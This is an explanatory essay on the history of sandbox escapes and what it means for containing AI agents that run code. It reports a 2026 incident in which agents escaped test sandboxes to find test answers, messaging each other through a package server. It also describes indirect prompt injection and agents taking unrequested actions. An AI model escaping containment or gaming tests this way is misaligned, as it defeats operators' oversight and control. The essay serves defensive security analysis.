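# What decades of sandbox escapes imply for containing AI agents that run code

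## What is a sandbox, and what is it asked to do for an AI agent?

A sandbox is a restricted environment in which untrusted code runs, cut off from the machine around it and usually from the open network. Programmers have worked on such environments since the 1970s, first for shared mainframes and later for web browsers and cloud services. The newest use is for AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them edit files, run commands and act on the results. Many people run agents without a sandbox. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) reports an informal survey in which fewer than 40% of the 68 respondents who used coding agents ran them in one. Prasakis recruited the respondents through professional and university networks and treats the figure as anecdotal.

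Suppose an office manager asks an AI agent to chart last year's sales. The agent writes a short Python script that opens a file called sales.csv, adds up the figures by month and saves a picture of the chart. It runs the script, gets an error message, corrects the script and runs it again. The machine that runs the script, together with its operating system, is called the host. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls the disk, the network connection and the memory of every program.

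Adding up the figures takes only processor time and memory, but opening sales.csv requires a system call, a request that passes control to the kernel. The kernel checks whether the account running the script may read the file, then fetches it or refuses. According to the *Sandbox FAQ* for Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is built, code on Windows can use the disk, keyboard or screen only through system calls. Linux works the same way. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) reports that even a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, and a typical installation of Ubuntu Linux needs 224.

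The kernel checks permissions by account, and the script runs under the manager's account. It could therefore read the manager's saved passwords or delete a folder of contracts, and the kernel would not block it. A sandbox adds a barrier that allows only the access the task needs. An escape happens when code inside the sandbox gains access that the sandbox should have denied.

How hard that is depends partly on the attack surface, which is all the code outside the sandbox that code inside it can reach. Any of that outside code may contain a mistake, so designers try to expose little of it. gVisor's *Security Model*, the documentation of an open-source sandbox from Google, defines attack surface by the possible interactions between a malicious application and the rest of the system.

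### Where the barrier can stand

A language sandbox relies on the interpreter, the program that runs the Python script, to refuse certain operations, such as loading a module that can delete files. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, offers an executor of this type for agent-written code in its smolagents library. The script still runs in the interpreter's own process, so if it gets past the checks, it can do anything on the host that the interpreter's account is allowed to do. The library's manual, *Python code executors*, warns that the local executor "is not a security sandbox" and recommends a remote executor for untrusted code.

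That executor also has a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail*, from the US government's vulnerability database, describes an escape from smolagents 1.14.0 and attributes it to inadequate restriction of Python code. A zero-day, by contrast, is a flaw that someone exploits before the software's maintainers know about it, so they have had no chance to prepare a fix.

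Web browsers have a similar problem, because any page may contain code from a stranger. A browser sandbox splits the browser into separate processes. Chromium's design document, *Sandbox*, describes a "target" process that handles the page and a privileged "broker" that handles everything sensitive. The target can freely use only processor time and memory. For anything else, it sends a request over a channel that the broker has opened, and the broker checks the request against a policy. One design principle is "Assume sandboxed code is malicious code". Such code can still send messages to the broker. It can also reach the kernel, because Windows, according to the document, offers no practical way to stop sandboxed code from calling system services. Chromium has since blocked its page-handling processes from using one part of the Windows kernel, but they can still reach other parts.

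A container isolates a script with kernel settings. The script gets its own file tree, process list and network interface, and a filter can block particular system calls. Calls that the filter allows go straight to the host's kernel. gVisor's developers, who offer a rival design, write that the confined program is "only one system call away from host compromise". *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on the container-management system Kubernetes, also holds that a single kernel vulnerability is enough for escape. Operators can tighten the filter, but blocking too many calls breaks programs that need them.

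A virtual machine gives the script its own kernel. The request for sales.csv goes to this guest kernel, which the design treats as untrusted, so a script that took it over completely would still be inside the virtual machine. The hypervisor sits between the guest kernel and the host. It is the software that runs the virtual machine and imitates a disk, a network card and other hardware for it. The script can attack this software, which can be large. QEMU, a common choice for imitating the hardware, had more than 1.4 million lines of code when Agache and colleagues wrote their paper, and KVM, the part of Linux that works with it, added 120,000.

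A microVM is a small virtual machine with most of the emulated hardware left out. Amazon built Firecracker, the microVM software that Agache and colleagues describe, for cloud services that run very large numbers of customers' programs. It leaves out many features, including USB, sound and video devices, and has about 50,000 lines of code. It takes under 125 milliseconds to start up and begin running application code.

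gVisor itself is a userspace kernel: an ordinary program, called the Sentry, that answers the script's system calls from its own reimplementation of Linux. It passes none of them through to the host, though it makes a limited set of calls of its own when it needs something from there. The script can therefore attack the Sentry, and a helper process that manages files. According to gVisor, an intruder would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host kernel, which have no code in common.

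In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) measured these differences in five products for running AI-written code. They ran a small Python data-analysis task a hundred times in each product at its default settings and counted how many different system calls the sandbox software made to the host kernel.

| Product | Kind of sandbox | Different host system calls |
|---|---|---|
| Arrakis | microVM | 8 |
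| E2B | microVM | 13 |
| Microsandbox | microVM | 25 |
| gVisor | userspace kernel | 41 |
| Daytona | container | 62 |

These counts come from a benign script. Hostile code would try system calls that no data analysis makes, and the filter on the sandbox software would then limit it. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that E2B's filter allowed 55 system calls and gVisor's allowed 84, while the container process they examined in Daytona had no such filter.

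### Broken walls, open doors and misused keys

Suppose the sales figures turn up on a stranger's server. The script may have broken the sandbox's boundary by exploiting a bug in the interpreter, the kernel or the hypervisor to do something the software should have blocked. The remedy is to patch the bug.

The operator may also have misconfigured the boundary, for example by sharing the whole disk with the sandbox or leaving a password inside it. gVisor has a command, documented as a convenience for testing, that gives the sandbox read access to the host's entire filesystem. An operator who relied on it for real work would expose every file on the machine, and no patch would help, because the software would be following its settings. This is still an escape, since the script gets access to things the operator meant to keep from it.

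Misuse of granted access is different from an escape. The agent had permission to read sales.csv because it needed the data for the chart. It may also have had a permitted channel, which is a connection out of the sandbox that the operator allows on purpose. For example, a script that draws charts often needs an extra software package, so the operator lets it contact a package server. If the sales figures leave through that connection, the sandbox has still worked as configured. gVisor's documentation lists this as something gVisor cannot prevent, since an attacker who takes over the confined program keeps whatever access the sandbox was set up to provide. The operator's only remedy is to grant less access, which reduces the number of jobs the agent can do.

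Misuse can also occur without malice. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers and highlights one that measured how often agents take harmless actions nobody requested. The rate reached 17.1% under realistic prompts. None of the access-control papers in the survey addressed this problem.

Much of the public evidence covers only attacks that break a security boundary. Pwn2Own, a contest that pays for working attacks on popular software, added a category for coding agents at its 2026 Berlin event. According to Rashidi, the rules excluded manipulations of the model that crossed no security boundary, as well as attacks that required the user to have switched the agent to an unsafe or permissionless mode. These exclusions make sense for a contest about product flaws, but such contests, like catalogues of CVEs, will understate how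 often containment fails because of bad settings or broad permissions.

A single incident can combine these failures. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes test sandboxes that had no internet access but let agents contact an internal package server. Agents used the server to leave messages for one another and exploited a flaw in it to reach the internet. The flaw was in the server, not the sandbox, but the operator had added the server to the attack surface by opening a channel to it.

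For this reason, Prasakis treats the boundary toward the host separately from the boundary toward the network. The host boundary protects the manager's machine. The network boundary protects the data inside the sandbox from theft and outsiders from possible attacks by the agent. Even a microVM that the agent could not escape would not stop it from misusing a badly chosen network permission.

### The confinement problem

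Researchers have worried about data leaving a sandbox since the field began. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives confidential data to a service, a program owned by someone else. Designers already knew how to keep the service from accessing the customer's other data. They still had to stop it from passing its input to its owner, which Lampson named the confinement problem.

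Lampson sorted leaks by the channel they use. Storage channels are places that the service can write and an outsider can read, such as a temporary file. Legitimate channels are meant to carry some information out, but can carry more than they should. The service has to send a bill, for instance, and the amount can encode a few bits of the customer's data. Covert channels were never meant to carry information at all. A program can alternate between heavy and light use of the machine, and another program running at the same time can read the changes in its own speed as a signal. Such a channel may be slow and noisy, but suitable coding makes it reliable as long as the first program has some effect on the second's speed.

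Forbidden writes are easier to stop than leaks because a write has a definite target. The system can record who may change which file and check each request against that record. But a confined program can leak data through any effect that it can cause and an outsider can observe, and no complete list of such effects exists. Lampson's remedy required the designer to list and block every channel, yet he doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in even a moderately complex system. Leaks are also harder for a customer to notice, since they generally leave no sign, whereas a service that computes wrongly gives the customer a wrong answer as evidence.

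Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would solve the problem, but Lampson rejected this rule as impractical because the program could not even open a file. He proposed instead that the customer trust the supervisor, roughly today's kernel or hypervisor, and decide in advance what the program may send through its legitimate and covert channels. A customer who found that too burdensome could accept some leakage and cap its rate.

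Steven Lipner concluded in 1975, in a passage quoted in lecture slides from Purdue University, that systems could close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing covert channels brought a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty". Saltzer (1975) pointed out in *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem* that one of the rules for closing storage channels could itself open a new channel. On Multics, an influential early time-sharing system, two engineers sent messages through the timing of memory operations while the system still enforced its rules against forbidden writes. One of them recalls on Multicians, a website about Multics history, that the channel was about as fast as e-mail for short messages.

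Current products have not closed this gap. gVisor relies on the host and the chip maker to deal with hardware side channels, through which a program infers secrets from the behaviour of a shared processor. Virtual machines do not stop them either, according to the gVisor project. For the office manager, the legitimate channel probably matters more. The agent has to return a chart and a few sentences of explanation, and no sandbox can check whether they contain only what the manager asked for.

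### Why an agent is an unusual tenant

For Chromium, the sandbox is a second line of defence. An attacker must first find a flaw in the code that displays web pages before they can run anything inside the sandbox. An agent needs no such flaw, because its job is to run code it has just written.

Cloud companies have accepted something similar for years. Amazon's Lambda service runs arbitrary Linux programs that customers upload, which is why Amazon wanted microVMs. An agent differs from a Lambda customer's program in two ways. It often works on the operator's own files, sometimes with the operator's passwords, while the customer's program comes with its own data. It can also read the error message from a failed attempt and write a different script, repeatedly, with no person involved. Prasakis therefore treats the agent as the adversary and assumes it has full control of everything inside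 the sandbox, whatever the reason for its hostility.

An agent can become that adversary in two main ways. NIST, the US standards institute, named both in a January 2026 request for information on agent security. In the first, text that the agent reads hijacks it. A language model receives its instructions and its working material as the same kind of text, so a sentence planted in a web page or in a cell of sales.csv can act as a command. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It can combine with an ordinary software flaw. OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025) records another escape from the smolagents executor, one that requires a prompt injection to make the agent write the malicious code. NIST also mentions models whose training data someone has poisoned, so the outsider's influence is present before the agent starts running.

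In the second, the agent pursues its own aim, with no outsider involved. NIST's examples are misaligned objectives and specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a task in a way its author did not intend. The 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's agents are a case of this kind. OpenAI attributes them largely to attempts to cheat on test questions by finding the answers online, and writes of "dangerous actions that no human directed".

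The sandbox has the same job in both cases. Rashidi argues that a hijacked model gains nothing if the layer beneath it refuses the action, and the same holds for a model with its own aim. The two differ in what they need from outside the sandbox. Lampson's leaking service had an owner waiting for the data, and a hijacked agent has an attacker waiting for it, so blocking outside destinations can keep the attacker from getting it. OpenAI's agents were mostly trying to bring information in, so rules written only to keep secrets from leaving would have restricted the wrong direction of traffic.

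## How have sandboxes been broken since the 1970s?

Researchers or criminals have broken every widely used kind of sandbox, often within a few years of its release. Some developers then abandoned the sandbox, while others put a second barrier behind it. Nearly all patched flaws one at a time along the way.

### Multics and VM/370

Multics let many people use one large computer at once from terminals. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) traces its security to the original 1965 plan, which treated computing as a utility that customers with conflicting interests would share. By the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted to put Secret and Top Secret work on the same Multics machine at the Pentagon, and proposed a project to strengthen the system. Honeywell, the manufacturer, initially declined because it considered Multics secure enough already.

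Paul Karger and Roger Schell, then Air Force officers, spent March 1972 to June 1973 collecting evidence that Multics was not secure. They bought computer time at MIT as any customer could and got past the protections without using a privileged account there. They had first debugged their programs on an Air Force copy of Multics, so anyone watching the MIT machine would have had only one anomaly to notice. One flaw was in how the supervisor, the most privileged part of the system, handled the arguments that users' programs passed to it. According to Multicians, this flaw led two of the system's designers, Mike Schroeder and Jerry Saltzer, to propose hardware that checked the arguments automatically. Honeywell built that hardware into its next machine, the 6180.

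Karger and Schell also planted a harmless trap door in the copy of Multics that MIT used for development. A trap door is hidden code that lets its author into a system when given a signal. Honeywell shipped theirs to the Pentagon with the rest of the software, and nobody found it until about a year after the study came out, when it caused an odd error during a security audit at General Motors. Barriers between users could not have stopped it, because it was part of the operating system that enforced them.

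*Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974) judged Multics far better designed than its competitors but "not certifiably secure". Multics could serve users who all held clearances, but not an open population that might include professional attackers. For open use, Karger and Schell wanted a new core built as a reference monitor, an idea they took from an Air Force panel. A reference monitor checks programs' access to data. It has to resist tampering, run on every access, and be small enough for someone to prove it correct. Commercial systems of the time attempted only tamper resistance and failed to achieve it.

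MIT meanwhile repaired the existing system one hole at a time. Saltzer (1974) sent colleagues *Revision 6 of the list of Multics security holes*, which covered flaws that had been reported and verified but not yet fixed. Honeywell wrongly announced that all the problems were repaired and that the Air Force had certified the system. It later added stronger access controls for every customer, and in 1985 Multics earned a B2 rating, one of the higher grades on the US government's security scale. Honeywell, MIT, the research organisation MITRE and the Air Force had also begun designing the new core, but it was never completed. In August 1976 the Air Force ordered an end to all its computer security work. Karger and Schell describe the project as successful up to that point, and cheap by military standards.

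IBM's VM/370 gave each user a virtual machine with its own operating system. In *Hierarchical Approach to Computer System Integrity*, Donovan and Madnick (1975) argued that VM/370's three levels made it more secure than a conventional system with two, because a hostile program would have to defeat the operating system in its own virtual machine and then the software underneath.

Attanasio, Markstein and Phillips tested that lower level and published the results in IBM's own journal in 1976. Most of the weaknesses they found involved input and output, the part of the system that translates a virtual machine's requests to disks, printers and terminals into operations on real devices. They thought VM/370's best protection was the relative simplicity of its design.

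System Development Corporation, a defence contractor, responded by rebuilding VM/370 around a security kernel and called the result KVM/370 (no relation to the KVM in Linux). Gold, Linde and Cudney (1984) report that the work started as a small research project in 1976 and that implementation began in 1978. Because KVM/370 was a retrofit, they closed with advice on designing a more efficient system from scratch. Digital Equipment Corporation later built a similar kernel for its VAX computers, which Karger and Schell cite as a demonstration that a full commercial system could run on such a base. Digital cancelled the VAX kernel in 1990, before it went on sale. Karger and Schell report that vendors explained the absence of such systems from mainstream products by saying that customers would not pay for high assurance, while customers said that nobody had offered it to them.

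### Java applets

When Sun Microsystems released Java in 1995, it promised that browsers could run applets, small programs carried by web pages, without endangering the user's files. Java relied on three components for this. A verifier checked an applet's compiled code for forbidden operations before it ran, a class loader kept the applet's code separate from Java's own, and a security manager allowed or denied requests for files and network connections. All three ran in the same process as the applet, so a mistake in any of them could expose everything the user had access to.

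Drew Dean, Edward Felten and Dan Wallach of Princeton University found such mistakes within months. In February 1996 they showed that an applet could connect to machines it should not have been able to reach, and in March that it could run any code on the visitor's computer. Sun and Netscape, whose browser ran applets, released fixes that spring. In their paper *Java Security*, the three researchers attributed the flaws to coding errors, unintended interactions between features, and differences between the Java language and the compiled form that the verifier checked. They concluded that Java could not easily be made secure without significant redesign.

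Sun kept the basic design and extended it. From 1997, an applet with a trusted digital signature could run outside the sandbox. Java 2, released in December 1998, added finer permissions. It also checked the whole chain of callers before a sensitive operation, so that an applet could not use a privileged routine to do something the applet itself was not allowed to do. But Java's own library needed exceptions to this rule to work. The library kept growing, and one carelessly written routine in it could undo the check.

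Criminals used Java flaws on a large scale in 2012. The Flashback malware had infected around 600,000 Macs by April through a flaw that let an applet confuse one type of object with another. In August attackers were using a zero-day in which trusted library code performed a privileged operation on an applet's behalf, and Oracle, which had bought Sun, issued an emergency patch. Another zero-day of the same class followed in January 2013. Oracle patched it within days and changed the default settings so that unsigned applets needed the user's approval. The US government's computer emergency team still advised people to disable Java in their browsers, even after installing the update. A month later Facebook and Apple disclosed that intruders had entered employees' computers through the Java plug-in.

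Oracle blocked unsigned applets by default in January 2014, in effect abandoning the original promise that the sandbox could hold code from strangers. In 2015, Google removed Chrome's support for the kind of plug-in that ran applets. Oracle deprecated the Java plug-in in 2017 and dropped it from Java 11 in 2018. Java's developers permanently disabled the security manager in Java 24, released in March 2025. Java remains in wide use, but its users no longer rely on the language to confine hostile code.

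### Browser sandboxes since 2008

Google launched Chrome in September 2008 with the broker and target design described in the previous section. The sandbox was meant to stop attackers who had taken over the page-handling code from installing malware or reading the user's files. It was not designed to protect one website's data from another site's code once an attacker controlled the process that displayed both sites.

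Chrome's design had its first public trials at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest. Contestants broke other browsers there in 2009, 2010 and 2011, but nobody broke Chrome. This was weaker evidence of security than it seemed. Karger and Schell had pointed out in 1974 that a team of expert attackers can show that flaws exist but never that none do, and a contest's result also depends on who enters and what the prize is. In March 2012 the French company VUPEN broke Chrome at Pwn2Own. In the same week, Sergey Glazunov and a teenager who used the name Pinkie Pie each broke it at a rival contest run by Google. Google paid each of the two $60,000 and released fixes within about a day.

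Pinkie Pie had needed a chain of six bugs, which is a fair measure of what the sandbox had achieved, because a single bug in the page-handling code had often been enough to take over an older browser. VUPEN's entry shows a limit of relying on contests to get bugs fixed, because the rules let the company withhold its method of escaping the sandbox, and it did. Google had withdrawn its sponsorship of Pwn2Own over that rule.

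The next year a team from the British firm MWR Labs escaped by combining a flaw in Chrome's page-handling code with one in the part of the Windows kernel that manages windows and graphics. The broker's policy didn't prevent this because sandboxed code could call that part of the kernel directly. Chromium's developers later blocked those calls, which removed a whole group of possible escapes, including MWR's.

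They also added barriers that the 2008 design had left out. In January 2018, researchers published Spectre, a family of processor flaws that let a program infer data elsewhere in its own process. That summer, Chrome began putting each website in its own process for most desktop users, a change Google had been working on for years. In 2024 Google announced another barrier, inside the page-handling process, around the engine that runs JavaScript. Firefox originally did nearly everything in one process, so Mozilla had to split it up before it could confine the parts, which it did from 2016 on.

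Contestants at Pwn2Own still escape browser sandboxes. In March 2024 Manfred Paul escaped Firefox's at the Vancouver contest, and Mozilla released a fixed version the following day. All developers of major browsers still use sandboxes and still need to patch them.

### Virtual machine escapes

By the mid-2000s, virtual machines were common in offices and on servers, and many administrators treated one as equivalent to a separate computer. Theo de Raadt, the founder of the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, ridiculed that assumption in 2007. He saw no reason to expect that engineers who could not write an operating system without security holes could write a hypervisor without them.

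In 2009, Kostya Kortchinsky of the security firm Immunity demonstrated Cloudburst, a well-known attack that ran inside a VMware virtual machine and took control of the host through memory errors in the software that imitated a graphics card. VMware released a fix that April, and Kortchinsky presented the details at the Black Hat conference in July. The weak spot was again input and output, as Attanasio and colleagues had found in VM/370 in 1976.

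VENOM, a flaw that Jason Geffner of the firm CrowdStrike disclosed in May 2015, was in even less useful code. The Xen and KVM hypervisors both used a program called QEMU to imitate hardware, including a floppy disk controller that hardly anyone needed in 2015. Since 2004, the controller's code had contained a buffer overflow, a mistake that lets data spill past the memory set aside for it. Code in a virtual machine could use the overflow to crash the hypervisor process and potentially to run code on the host. Some administrators had disabled the virtual floppy drive, but a second bug left the controller's code reachable. QEMU's developers had a patch ready on the day of the announcement, and nobody reported attacks that used the flaw.

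Pwn2Own first offered a prize for escaping a VMware virtual machine in 2016, but nobody claimed it. Two Chinese teams succeeded in 2017. Qihoo 360's team received $105,000 for an attack that started with a web page opened inside the virtual machine and went through the Edge browser and the Windows kernel to reach the host. VMware issued patches 11 days later. Researchers from the South Korean company Theori made a comparable escape in March 2024.

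VMware patched flaws as they appeared, while some cloud companies wrote new software instead. Google replaced QEMU with its own code, which it described in 2017 as one of the ways it had hardened its cloud. Amazon released Firecracker the next year, leaving out most of the emulated devices, such as the floppy controller, to avoid flaws in them. Both systems still rely on KVM. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) reports an escape through a KVM flaw, which a researcher found in a service that runs AI agents' code in Firecracker.

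### Container escapes since 2014

Docker, released in 2013, made containers popular as a way to package software. Its developers promised less than Sun or IBM had. In June 2014, Sebastian Krahmer published a program that read files on the host from inside a Docker container. Docker's founder, Solomon Hykes, replied that the company did not claim its default settings could contain untrusted programs running with administrator rights.

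Linux divides the administrator's powers into a few dozen separate privileges. The escape worked because Docker removed only the privileges that its developers considered dangerous, and they had missed one. Docker 1.0, which came out the same month, instead removed everything except a short list of privileges that containers were known to need. Developers would learn of an omission from this list when a program broke and someone complained, whereas the earlier omission had gone unnoticed until Krahmer used it.

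In February 2016 Docker added a default filter on system calls and an option that made a container's administrator an ordinary user on the host. Containers still shared the host's kernel, though, and these protections could not block attacks on every flaw in it. That October, researchers disclosed Dirty COW, a timing error in Linux's memory management that had been in the kernel since 2007. Others soon showed that it could be exploited from inside a container.

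The next two prominent escapes came from runc, the small program that Docker and most of its competitors use to start containers. It runs on the host with high privileges and sets up the barrier before the confined program starts, so it handles objects from both the host and the container. Adam Iwaniuk and Borys Popławski found that a malicious container could overwrite runc's own program file on the host and gain full control of the machine. The maintainers disclosed the flaw in February 2019 and changed runc to run from a protected copy of itself. In January 2024 they fixed another flaw, reported by Rory McNamara of the security company Snyk, in which runc left open a handle to a host directory that a container could inherit. They have fixed more flaws since, most recently in November 2025.

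Other developers concluded that the problem was the shared kernel. Kata Containers, announced in December 2017, runs each container in a small virtual machine, and Google released gVisor as open source in May 2018. Both make programs slower or less compatible, but a single flaw in the host's kernel is less likely to let a program escape.

Many operators have instead added monitoring software that learns how a container normally behaves and raises an alarm when the behaviour changes. Haq, Nguyen and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Analysis and Evaluation of Docker Container Attack and Defense Mechanisms*, tested such tools on 51 real vulnerabilities, not all of them escapes, and considered them promising but impractical because they raised too many false alarms. Karger and Schell also objected to this kind of defence, because they had erased the traces of their own intrusion in their Multics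 study and expected a professional to do the same before any administrator could act.

### vm2, abandoned and revived

Patrik Simek started vm2 in about 2014 to run untrusted JavaScript in Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. He wanted the untrusted code to run in the same process as the application that used it, because communication within a process is fast. Java applets worked the same way, and so does the local Python executor that Hugging Face offers for code written by agents.

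Two earlier JavaScript sandboxes, Google's Caja and Douglas Crockford's ADsafe, confined code from different parties within a single web page. AlHamdan and Staicu (2023) explain in *Sanddriller* that developers mostly abandoned both, partly because of their many vulnerabilities and partly because browsers had come to offer safer ways of separating code. The idea revived on servers, where vm2 had about 3.5 million downloads a week in October 2022, while isolated-vm, a library with stronger separation, had about 12,000. AlHamdan and Staicu attribute the difference to speed and to how easily lighter sandboxes like vm2 let the host program and the sandboxed code share complex objects.

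vm2 began with a module built into Node.js whose documentation warns that it "is not a security mechanism". Around this, Simek placed a layer of proxies, stand-ins that intercept every use of an object from the other side. If a single object from the host gets through without its proxy, the untrusted code can follow that object's connections to the rest of the application and then to the machine. The project's front page nevertheless promised to run untrusted code "Securely!" and described vm2 as "immune to all known methods of attacks". Simek later wrote that the maintainers had known from the outset how arduous the job would be, and that "the thrill of the chase" had kept them going.

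AlHamdan and Staicu counted 15 known breakouts from vm2, all already fixed. They built a tool that ran tens of thousands of ordinary JavaScript test programs in six sandboxes, including vm2, and checked for objects that had crossed the sandbox boundary unprotected. It raised 115,085 alarms, which they traced to 13 distinct problems, including eight previously unknown escapes. One critical escape from vm2 relied on a recent JavaScript feature that the sandbox did not handle. vm2's maintainers then banned that feature inside the sandbox.

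This was the usual way of fixing vm2, and it required the maintainers to keep up with every change to JavaScript and Node.js. In the spring of 2023 they released a series of fixes, ending with version 3.9.19 on 16 May. A week later SeungHyun Lee of KAIST, a South Korean university, reported further escapes. The maintainer who handled most repairs, known online as XmiliaH, wrote in *Discontinued*, the public thread about vm2's end, that fixing them would require a different sandboxing strategy. Most of the new flaws arose where Node.js handled operations that the maintainers had expected the JavaScript engine to handle. When a user asked why nobody had looked there earlier, XmiliaH cited a lack of time.

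Simek announced the end of the project. On 12 July, GitHub published advisories for two escapes that had no fix, as Vonblankenburg recounts in *The indomitable maintainer spirit versus the indifferent cruelty of JavaScript* (2023). Lee and the maintainers agreed to hold back the working demonstration for 28 days to give users time to switch. Simek recommended isolated-vm, which runs untrusted code in a separate instance of the JavaScript engine. However, AlHamdan and Staicu had found that the untrusted code could use any object an application shared with it to run arbitrary code in the application. The isolated-vm maintainers first replied that users already knew about this, then fixed it.

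vm2 came back on 24 October 2025, when Simek released version 3.10. heise's *JavaScript Sandbox vm2* notes that he titled the change "Resurrection" and gave no reason for it, although he had been clear about his reasons for stopping. The first critical escape from the new version became public in January 2026. The cause was an old type of mistake: vm2 cleaned up errors on their way into the sandbox along one path and had missed a second, parallel one. The Hacker News (2026) lists seven earlier escapes from 2022 and 2023 alone.

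Many more followed. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package* has 45 entries for 2026, though some concern crashes or information leaks and others apply only to risky settings. Several describe incomplete fixes, including the one for CVE-2023-37903, a flaw that had helped to end the project in 2023. On 27 September the threat-intelligence service OffSeq (2026) rated as critical another flaw, in how vm2 decides which outside modules the confined code may load. Version 3.12.2, which Simek had released on 8 September, fixed that flaw and was still the latest version in mid-November. Versio.io's *vm2 releases, versions & end-of-life (EOL) dates* (2026) lists known vulnerabilities in 37 of the 38 versions it tracks.

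In-process sandboxes with a stricter design also need repairs. WebAssembly is a compact code format designed from the start for running untrusted programs, and Wasmtime is a widely used program for running it on servers. The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) reports that Wasmtime's developers fixed two critical flaws in October. Both were in Cranelift, the component that translates WebAssembly into processor instructions.

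The biggest change at vm2 since its revival is that the project no longer claims immunity. On its front page, it now advises readers to expect new escapes, update promptly and never rely on vm2 as the only defence. The project still considers the library suitable for code from fairly trusted sources, such as plug-ins by authors the operator has vetted. For code from completely untrusted sources, it strongly recommends using something else, such as gVisor, Firecracker or isolated-vm, though it warns that isolated-vm is now in maintenance mode.

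## How often are escapes found, and what do the counts show?

Five programs that isolate AI-written code received 11 CVEs between 20 May 2024 and 20 May 2026. Seven described escapes or possible escapes. Andronchik and Lokhmakov compiled this count in the same study as their system call measurements. The count depends partly on how hard people searched, where they reported what they found and what they counted as an escape, so it does not give the chance that a particular sandbox will fail.

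The study compares five products but counts CVEs for their engines, the underlying software that does the isolating. E2B, for example, is built on Amazon's Firecracker, and Daytona on runc. Andronchik and Lokhmakov looked at six things: the attack surface toward the host, how much a sandbox reveals about the host, which extra protections an operator can add, CVE history, the speed of updates, and fuzzing (automated testing with huge numbers of unusual inputs). They ran the hands-on tests on one Linux server. For CVE history, they searched six kinds of public source, including NVD, GitHub's security advisories and the vendors' own lists. They did not rerun old attacks, since one attack tests one bug, not a whole class of them, and they declined to combine the six results into an overall score.

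The study assumes an operator that runs untrusted code on machines it owns and trusts. It therefore leaves out attacks between customers who share a server, processor side channels, and attacks on the software that manages the sandboxes, all of which a cloud company would have to consider.

| Engine | Product | Kind of sandbox | CVEs | Escapes or possible escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| runc | Daytona | container | 4 | 4 |
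| gVisor | gVisor | userspace kernel | 3 | 0 |
| Firecracker | E2B | microVM | 2 | 2 |
| Cloud Hypervisor | Arrakis | microVM | 2 | 1 |
| libkrun | Microsandbox | microVM | 0 | 0 |

Of the four CVEs that were not escapes, three leaked information about the host and one gave a program extra privileges inside the sandbox. Four of the seven escapes are listed without qualification. Two others, one in Firecracker and one in Cloud Hypervisor, are memory errors that might lead to an escape, though nobody had published a complete one. Andronchik and Lokhmakov label the remaining one, one of the runc flaws, "limited". They call Firecracker's two flaws, both from 2026, its first published escape-class CVEs, but elsewhere they list a Firecracker memory error from before 2021 as a potential escape.

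### The kernel's 3,500

The Linux kernel had about 3,500 CVEs in the same two years, or nearly five a day. This figure isn't comparable with the other 11, because the kernel's developers give a CVE number to almost any fixed bug that could conceivably affect security, and many of those bugs are in code that a sandboxed program cannot reach. Andronchik and Lokhmakov considered it infeasible to sort through them one by one. The total also keeps growing after the fact. Between two of their searches, six weeks apart, the number of kernel CVEs recorded for May 2025 rose from 28 to 86.

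The kernel still matters, because two virtual machine escapes that became public in 2026 were kernel flaws. *Januscape Linux VM Escape Flaw Affects Intel and AMD Systems* (Underhill, 2026) describes a flaw in KVM that had reportedly existed for about 16 years before developers fixed it in June. The other is the flaw that the researcher Yibelo found in Vercel's sandbox service. In early October, Firerun said the flaw was in KVM, but Yibelo's *PwnEscape* locates it in the kernel's networking code. According to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026), code in Vercel's live sandboxes could use the flaw to read the host's memory, but Yibelo ran code on a host only in lab tests.

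Vercel's sandboxes run on Firecracker, but neither flaw counts as a Firecracker CVE. Andronchik and Lokhmakov had assumed that a program can escape a microVM through a flaw in the host's kernel only if the microVM's own software also has a bug. Yibelo's result contradicts this, so someone who judged Firecracker by its two CVEs would have missed an escape route that worked against a product built on it.

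### Older counts

*Towards Improving Container Security by Preventing Runtime Escapes*, by Reeves, Tian and colleagues, reports 59 CVEs found in a search of NVD for 11 container runtimes, the programs that start and manage containers. The CVEs date from January 2016 to March 2021. Docker had 19, Singularity 10 and runc four. A CVE entry usually contains only a short description, so the researchers looked for public demonstrations to learn what each flaw allowed. They found demonstrations for 28 CVEs, 13 of which allowed escape. Because some demonstrations used several flaws, the 13 CVEs correspond to nine attacks.

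The 59 include the 2019 runc flaw three times, once each for runc, LXC and Docker. The 13 omit two faulty patches that had reopened older escape flaws, because Reeves and colleagues put those in a separate category. They also point out that the 31 CVEs without a public demonstration may be just as exploitable, since attackers may be keeping working attacks secret or a vendor may have asked researchers not to publish.

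Reeves and colleagues counted 13 escapes in 11 runtimes over five and a quarter years, or about one per runtime every four and a half years. In a newer study, Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted seven in five engines over two years, or one per engine every 17 months. The higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that sandboxes have become three times as easy to break, because Reeves and colleagues required a public demonstration of each escape, while Andronchik and Lokhmakov included flaws that might allow one. The two studies also share only two engines, runc and gVisor.

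CVE totals are an even poorer guide to escapes for browsers. Most browser CVEs concern the page-handling code inside the sandbox, and an escape can depend on a bug in other software, which a list of the browser's flaws would not include. MWR Labs' escape from Chrome, for example, used a bug in Windows.

### Bounties and attacks in the wild

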